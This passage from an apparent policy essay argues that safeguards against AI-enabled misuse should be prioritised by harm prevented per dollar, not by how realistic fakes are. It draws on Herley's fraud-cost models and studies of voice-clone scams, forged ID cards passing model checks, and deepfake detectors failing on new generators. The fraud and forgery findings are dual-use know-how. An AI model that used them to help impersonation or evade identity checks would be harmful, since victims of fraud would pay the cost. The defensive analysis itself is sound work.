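All these tests ask people to look for fakes, which scam victims usually have no reason to do. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that tests of fake speech overestimate people's ability to detect it because they remove the other cues that accompany a voice in everyday life. Even recognising a fake may not protect the victim. ViKing, the automated phone caller with stock voices, got sensitive information from many people who said they had recognised it as AI.

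### When realism decides the outcome

Realism matters most when the attacker has to pass a check that compares the fake with something genuine. For example, a mother may compare a voice with her memory of her son's, a bank may test a passport photo, or a court may examine a recording.

#### A familiar voice

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair received a scam call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from the other's phone number. The researchers found this combination highly persuasive. The experiment had only 14 participants and used both deceptions at once, so it can't show how much the voice and the trusted number each contributed.

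A clone may be less convincing to people who know the speaker well. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones and recordings of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the voice found the clones either less trustworthy than the recordings or about as trustworthy. The strangers tended to give the clones higher ratings. Most listening tests use strangers, so they may exaggerate how well a clone would fool the speaker's family.

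Participants in the scam-call experiment suggested that families agree on a codeword. This costs nothing and works however good the voice clone is, as long as the frightened person remembers to ask for it and the scammer hasn't learned it.

#### A document check

Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, tested publicly available AI models on synthetic identity cards of a kind the models had not seen before. Even the best model accepted more than 25% of the fakes as genuine at strict security settings. If a forger faced only such a check and bought photos for $15 each, he would spend an average of $60 on photos per success at a 25% pass rate.

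Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, is less worried. He found that image generators imitate the general look of a document but fail to reproduce the details a forensic expert would examine, such as the texture left by a printing method. He also suspects that underground sellers mostly paste new details into templates. Images from one such service contained traces of ordinary editing software.

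Vinogradov's study is small and relies on his own inspection of selected examples. Its results are also compatible with those of Das and colleagues, because an expert examining a physical document can see much more than software that receives a compressed phone photo. A forgery that would fail at a border may therefore still pass an app's check.

A better check can make it irrelevant how realistic a fake looks. Many passports contain a chip with cryptographically protected data, and a bank that reads the chip doesn't have to judge the picture by eye. But as Das and colleagues note, this needs a suitable device to read the chip and isn't suited to many remote checks.

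#### Fabricated evidence

Someone who fabricates a recording for a court case or a workplace complaint may need to fool only a few people once, so cheap mass production helps little. Those people may have weeks to examine the recording, so realism matters more than it does in a scam call.

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) report on an online game in which 1,768 people listened to real and synthetic speech and classified 68.7% of the clips correctly. A judge who relied on listening alone might therefore be wrong about three recordings in ten. The researchers' detection software was right 94.5% of the time, but such software can do much worse on speech from a system it wasn't trained on, so phone records and witnesses would still matter.

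### Why cost is a better starting point

Most fraud has to be profitable, but it doesn't have to pass such a demanding check. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) describe a thief who gets into bank accounts by learning the names of people's dogs. This may work occasionally, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the names are worth.

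Suppose finding each name takes $2 of labour, and one name in 10,000 leads to a theft of $1,000. A million names cost $2 million to find and bring in $100,000. If an AI agent finds each name for a cent, the names cost $10,000 and the thief makes $90,000. The attack involves no fakes, so a ranking by realism would miss it.

Herley's model of the Nigerian scam also shows how quickly the number of victims can grow when attempts become cheaper. The scammer scores everyone by how likely they are to pay, then attacks everyone above a cut-off. The most profitable cut-off depends on a number that we can call the hurdle:

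hurdle = (people who won't pay ÷ people who will) × (cost of a failed attempt ÷ gain from a success)

Suppose that someone who would pay outscores someone who wouldn't 90% of the time. In Herley's model, a scammer facing a hurdle of 1,000 then attacks only 0.19% of the people who would pay, while one facing a hurdle of 100 attacks 5.18% of them.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 in a population of 200 million would pay a scammer, and that a success earns ten times what a failure costs. The hurdle is about 1,000, and the scammer finds 38 of the 20,000 possible victims. If AI makes each attempt ten times cheaper, without making the scam more realistic or people more gullible, the hurdle falls to about 100 and he finds roughly 1,040 victims, 27 times as many.

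An attack that already reaches most of its possible victims has much less room to grow. At a hurdle of 1, the scammer attacks 82% of them, so even free attempts would raise that number by only about 22%. A 90% fall in cost can therefore increase one crime enormously and another hardly at all. The calculation also assumes that the scammer can collect from everyone he finds.

### A rule for the next dollar

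Cost helps predict which attacks will grow, but a safeguards budget should also reflect how much damage they do and whether anything can stop them. Herley suggests ranking attacks by their probable harm to the population. A budget that also accounts for how well safeguards work should put the next dollar where it prevents the most harm.

harm prevented per dollar = (current yearly harm × expected growth × share prevented) ÷ cost of the safeguard

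"Expected growth" is the factor by which AI is likely to multiply the harm. The table applies the rule to two invented threats, both with an expected growth of 1.

| Threat | Yearly loss | Share that $1 million of safeguards prevents | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 2% | $2 million |
| B | $20 million | 30% | $6 million |

B comes first, even if AI has cut attackers' costs by 90% for A and only 20% for B. Allocating the budget by either cost savings or total loss would have put A first and prevented a third as much harm.

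Attackers' savings enter the rule through the growth factor, which could reverse the order. If AI were about to multiply A's losses by more than three while B's stayed the same, A would come first.

The order can also change after the first million. If a second million spent on B would prevent only 5% of the remaining $14 million, it would save $700,000. The second million should then go to A, where it would save $2 million.

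Different safeguards apply to different parts of the loss. A payment hold applies to all of B's $20 million in losses, but a block on one company's model applies only to losses from attackers who use that model and can't switch to another. If that model's users cause a quarter of B's losses and the attackers behind half of those losses would switch, a perfect block would prevent at most $2.5 million.

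Some security economists would put more weight on cost. Herley describes a model by Böhme and Moore in which a defender invests most against the attack with the lowest expected cost. That suits one organisation facing an intruder who will take the easiest way in, but a government protecting millions of people from many kinds of attacker also has to compare how much harm each attack would do.

### Objections to following cost

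#### Some injuries have no price

Uplift per dollar misses most of the harm from fake sexual images, but the spending rule can still work for them if agencies count people harmed instead of money. For example, an agency could compare two safeguards by how many children each protects and how badly those children would otherwise have suffered.

Comparing such injuries with fraud losses is harder. Suppose $1 million could either prevent $6 million of fraud or stop 500 children from becoming victims of sexual images. An agency that chose to prevent the fraud would be treating each child's injury as worth less than $12,000. Most people would reject that choice, though they might disagree about the right figure. With a separate budget for these injuries, the agency would not have to pretend that the market has settled that figure.

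#### Rare catastrophes

Past losses are also a poor guide to an attack that has never happened but could kill very many people. With biological misuse, the main danger is that an AI model could supply a missing skill to someone who wants to cause mass harm. A lower cost per attempt matters less, because one success would be a disaster.

Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It saves five lives a year on average, but in almost every year it would seem to have done nothing. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so a capability threshold is more practical than estimating expected deaths. Developers test a model before release and add strong safeguards if it could give serious help with such an attack, however few people are likely to ask for it.

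Anthropic's September 2026 report treats biological misuse as one of seven areas of harm, including fraud and hacking. The company says it disrupted the misuse it found, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. This description is general and doesn't include a measure of how much risk those steps removed. Strict safeguards hinder legitimate biologists.

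#### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley's analysis covers criminals who want money. Anthropic also found suspected state groups, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals misusing its models. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, partly to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Unlike a thief, a spy agency doesn't have to earn back the cost of such a roundabout attack.

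Adding a few hundred dollars to a spy agency's costs won't deter it. But even a state has limited skilled staff, so a safeguard that wastes a month of their time may protect other targets. For this kind of attacker, the value of the information and the chance of stealing it are better guides than the price of the attempt.

Political deception can be very cheap. Barrington and colleagues describe calls in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice told tens of thousands of American voters not to vote in a primary. The political consultant behind the calls had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. A price ten times higher might not have stopped the consultant. He was later fined $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls was fined $1 million. Fines of that size give other phone companies a reason to check what they carry.

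#### Cheaper attacks may not become more common

Florêncio and Herley argue that many attacks can't be made profitable even when plenty of profitable targets exist. Cheaper messages make little difference if the attacker can't find those targets or collect the money. On Deezer, for instance, uploads of AI music grew much faster than listening.

The rule allows for this because it depends on growth in harm, not on the fall in cost. Investigators would treat a fall in cost as a prediction of harm and check it against the number of completed thefts, lowering the growth factor if thefts weren't increasing. Herley likewise gives priority to attacks with clear evidence of success. Waiting for that evidence, however, means that some people are harmed first.

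#### The estimates are uncertain and soon out of date

An estimate of what AI saves an attacker can be wrong within months, so ranges are easier to work with than single figures. Suppose threat A causes $100 million in losses and threat B causes $20 million. Spending $1 million on safeguards would prevent 1% to 4% of the losses from A, saving $1 million to $4 million, or 15% to 45% of the losses from B, saving $3 million to $9 million. A would be the better choice only if its safeguard performed near the top of its range and B's performed near the bottom.

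Herley cites Gordon and Loeb's suggestion that defenders hold back some of their spending until they know which attacks are most cost-effective. Waiting is reasonable for thefts that a bank can reverse, but not for biological attacks or intimate images, where nobody can undo the harm.

Measures of realism go out of date as well. Shykula and colleagues tested nine deepfake detectors trained on an older collection of face-swapped videos, and most did little better than chance on the new clips. Retraining the best one on clips from a single newer generator made it much better at recognising clips from three of the four commercial generators, but retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average performance. A company that relies on detection has to keep paying for new training data, and can't be sure in advance which data will help.

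#### People may stop trusting real recordings

The strongest evidence for paying attention to realism is that people have become more likely to mistake genuine recordings for fakes. Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game in 2021. Players recognised fake speech 71.2% of the time, almost as often as before (72.9%), but they recognised real speech only 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7%.

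The players chose to take part, and the later game used some newer real recordings that may have been harder to judge, so the drop may exaggerate how much public trust has changed. If the drop is real, it harms journalists, witnesses and people who phone their families for help, and neither fraud losses nor attackers' costs reflect that harm.

Guo and colleagues trained people to spot fakes by looking for specific flaws, such as hair that merges with skin. The training improved accuracy in most conditions, and a follow-up with 342 people five months later found no significant decline. Training that only made people more suspicious would help them catch more fakes but also lead them to reject more genuine recordings. Anyone who pays for training should therefore measure false alarms as well as missed fakes.

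### A mixed rule, and who could apply it

A mixed rule would first set money aside for catastrophic risks and for injuries that can't sensibly be priced. The rest would go wherever it prevents the most loss per dollar. Realism would matter when an attack has to pass a particular check, and the useful measure would be the share of fakes that pass.

| Kind of misuse | What should set the priority | Who can act |
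|---|---|---|
| Bulk fraud and extortion | Loss prevented per dollar | Banks, phone companies, platforms |
| Impersonation and forged documents | Share of fakes that pass the check, and the loss when one does | Whoever runs the check, such as a bank or an employer |
| Sexual images of real people | Number of people harmed and how seriously | Model developers, platforms, police |
| Spying and political interference | Value of the target and the chance of success | Model developers, governments, likely targets |
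| Rare catastrophes | Whether a model crosses a capability threshold | Model developers, governments |

None of these organisations can apply the whole rule alone. A model developer can test what its model makes possible and see some of the misuse, but it rarely learns whether a victim paid. A bank knows how much money left the account, but usually not whether a person or a model wrote the messages. A social media platform can count the people who saw a fraudulent advert, but it may never find out how much they lost.

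Their incentives differ too. Suppose a bank could spend $1 million on a system that prevents $1.5 million of fraud. If the bank repays only half of its customers' losses, as the sending bank does under the British rule, the system saves it $750,000. The bank would lose money by installing the system, although society would gain. A regulator could require the system or make the bank responsible for more of the loss.

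A developer that blocks scammers loses some honest customers to false alarms, while many of the scammers move to a competitor. It has little reason to spend more on safeguards unless its competitors do the same. Regulators can set minimum safeguards for all closed models, and these matter most for catastrophic risks.

A platform earns money from a scammer's adverts until it removes them. It will therefore tend to spend too little on checking advertisers unless it has to pay part of the victims' losses or faces fines. Stricter checks would delay honest small businesses, so the regulator should also take that delay into account.

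To estimate the growth factor, a regulator would need banks to record how each fraud began and which steps involved a call, a video or a long text conversation. Developers could report which of those steps their models helped with. The regulator could publish a range for each threat and update it every six months, which is about how long open-weight models have recently taken to match the best closed models at hacking.
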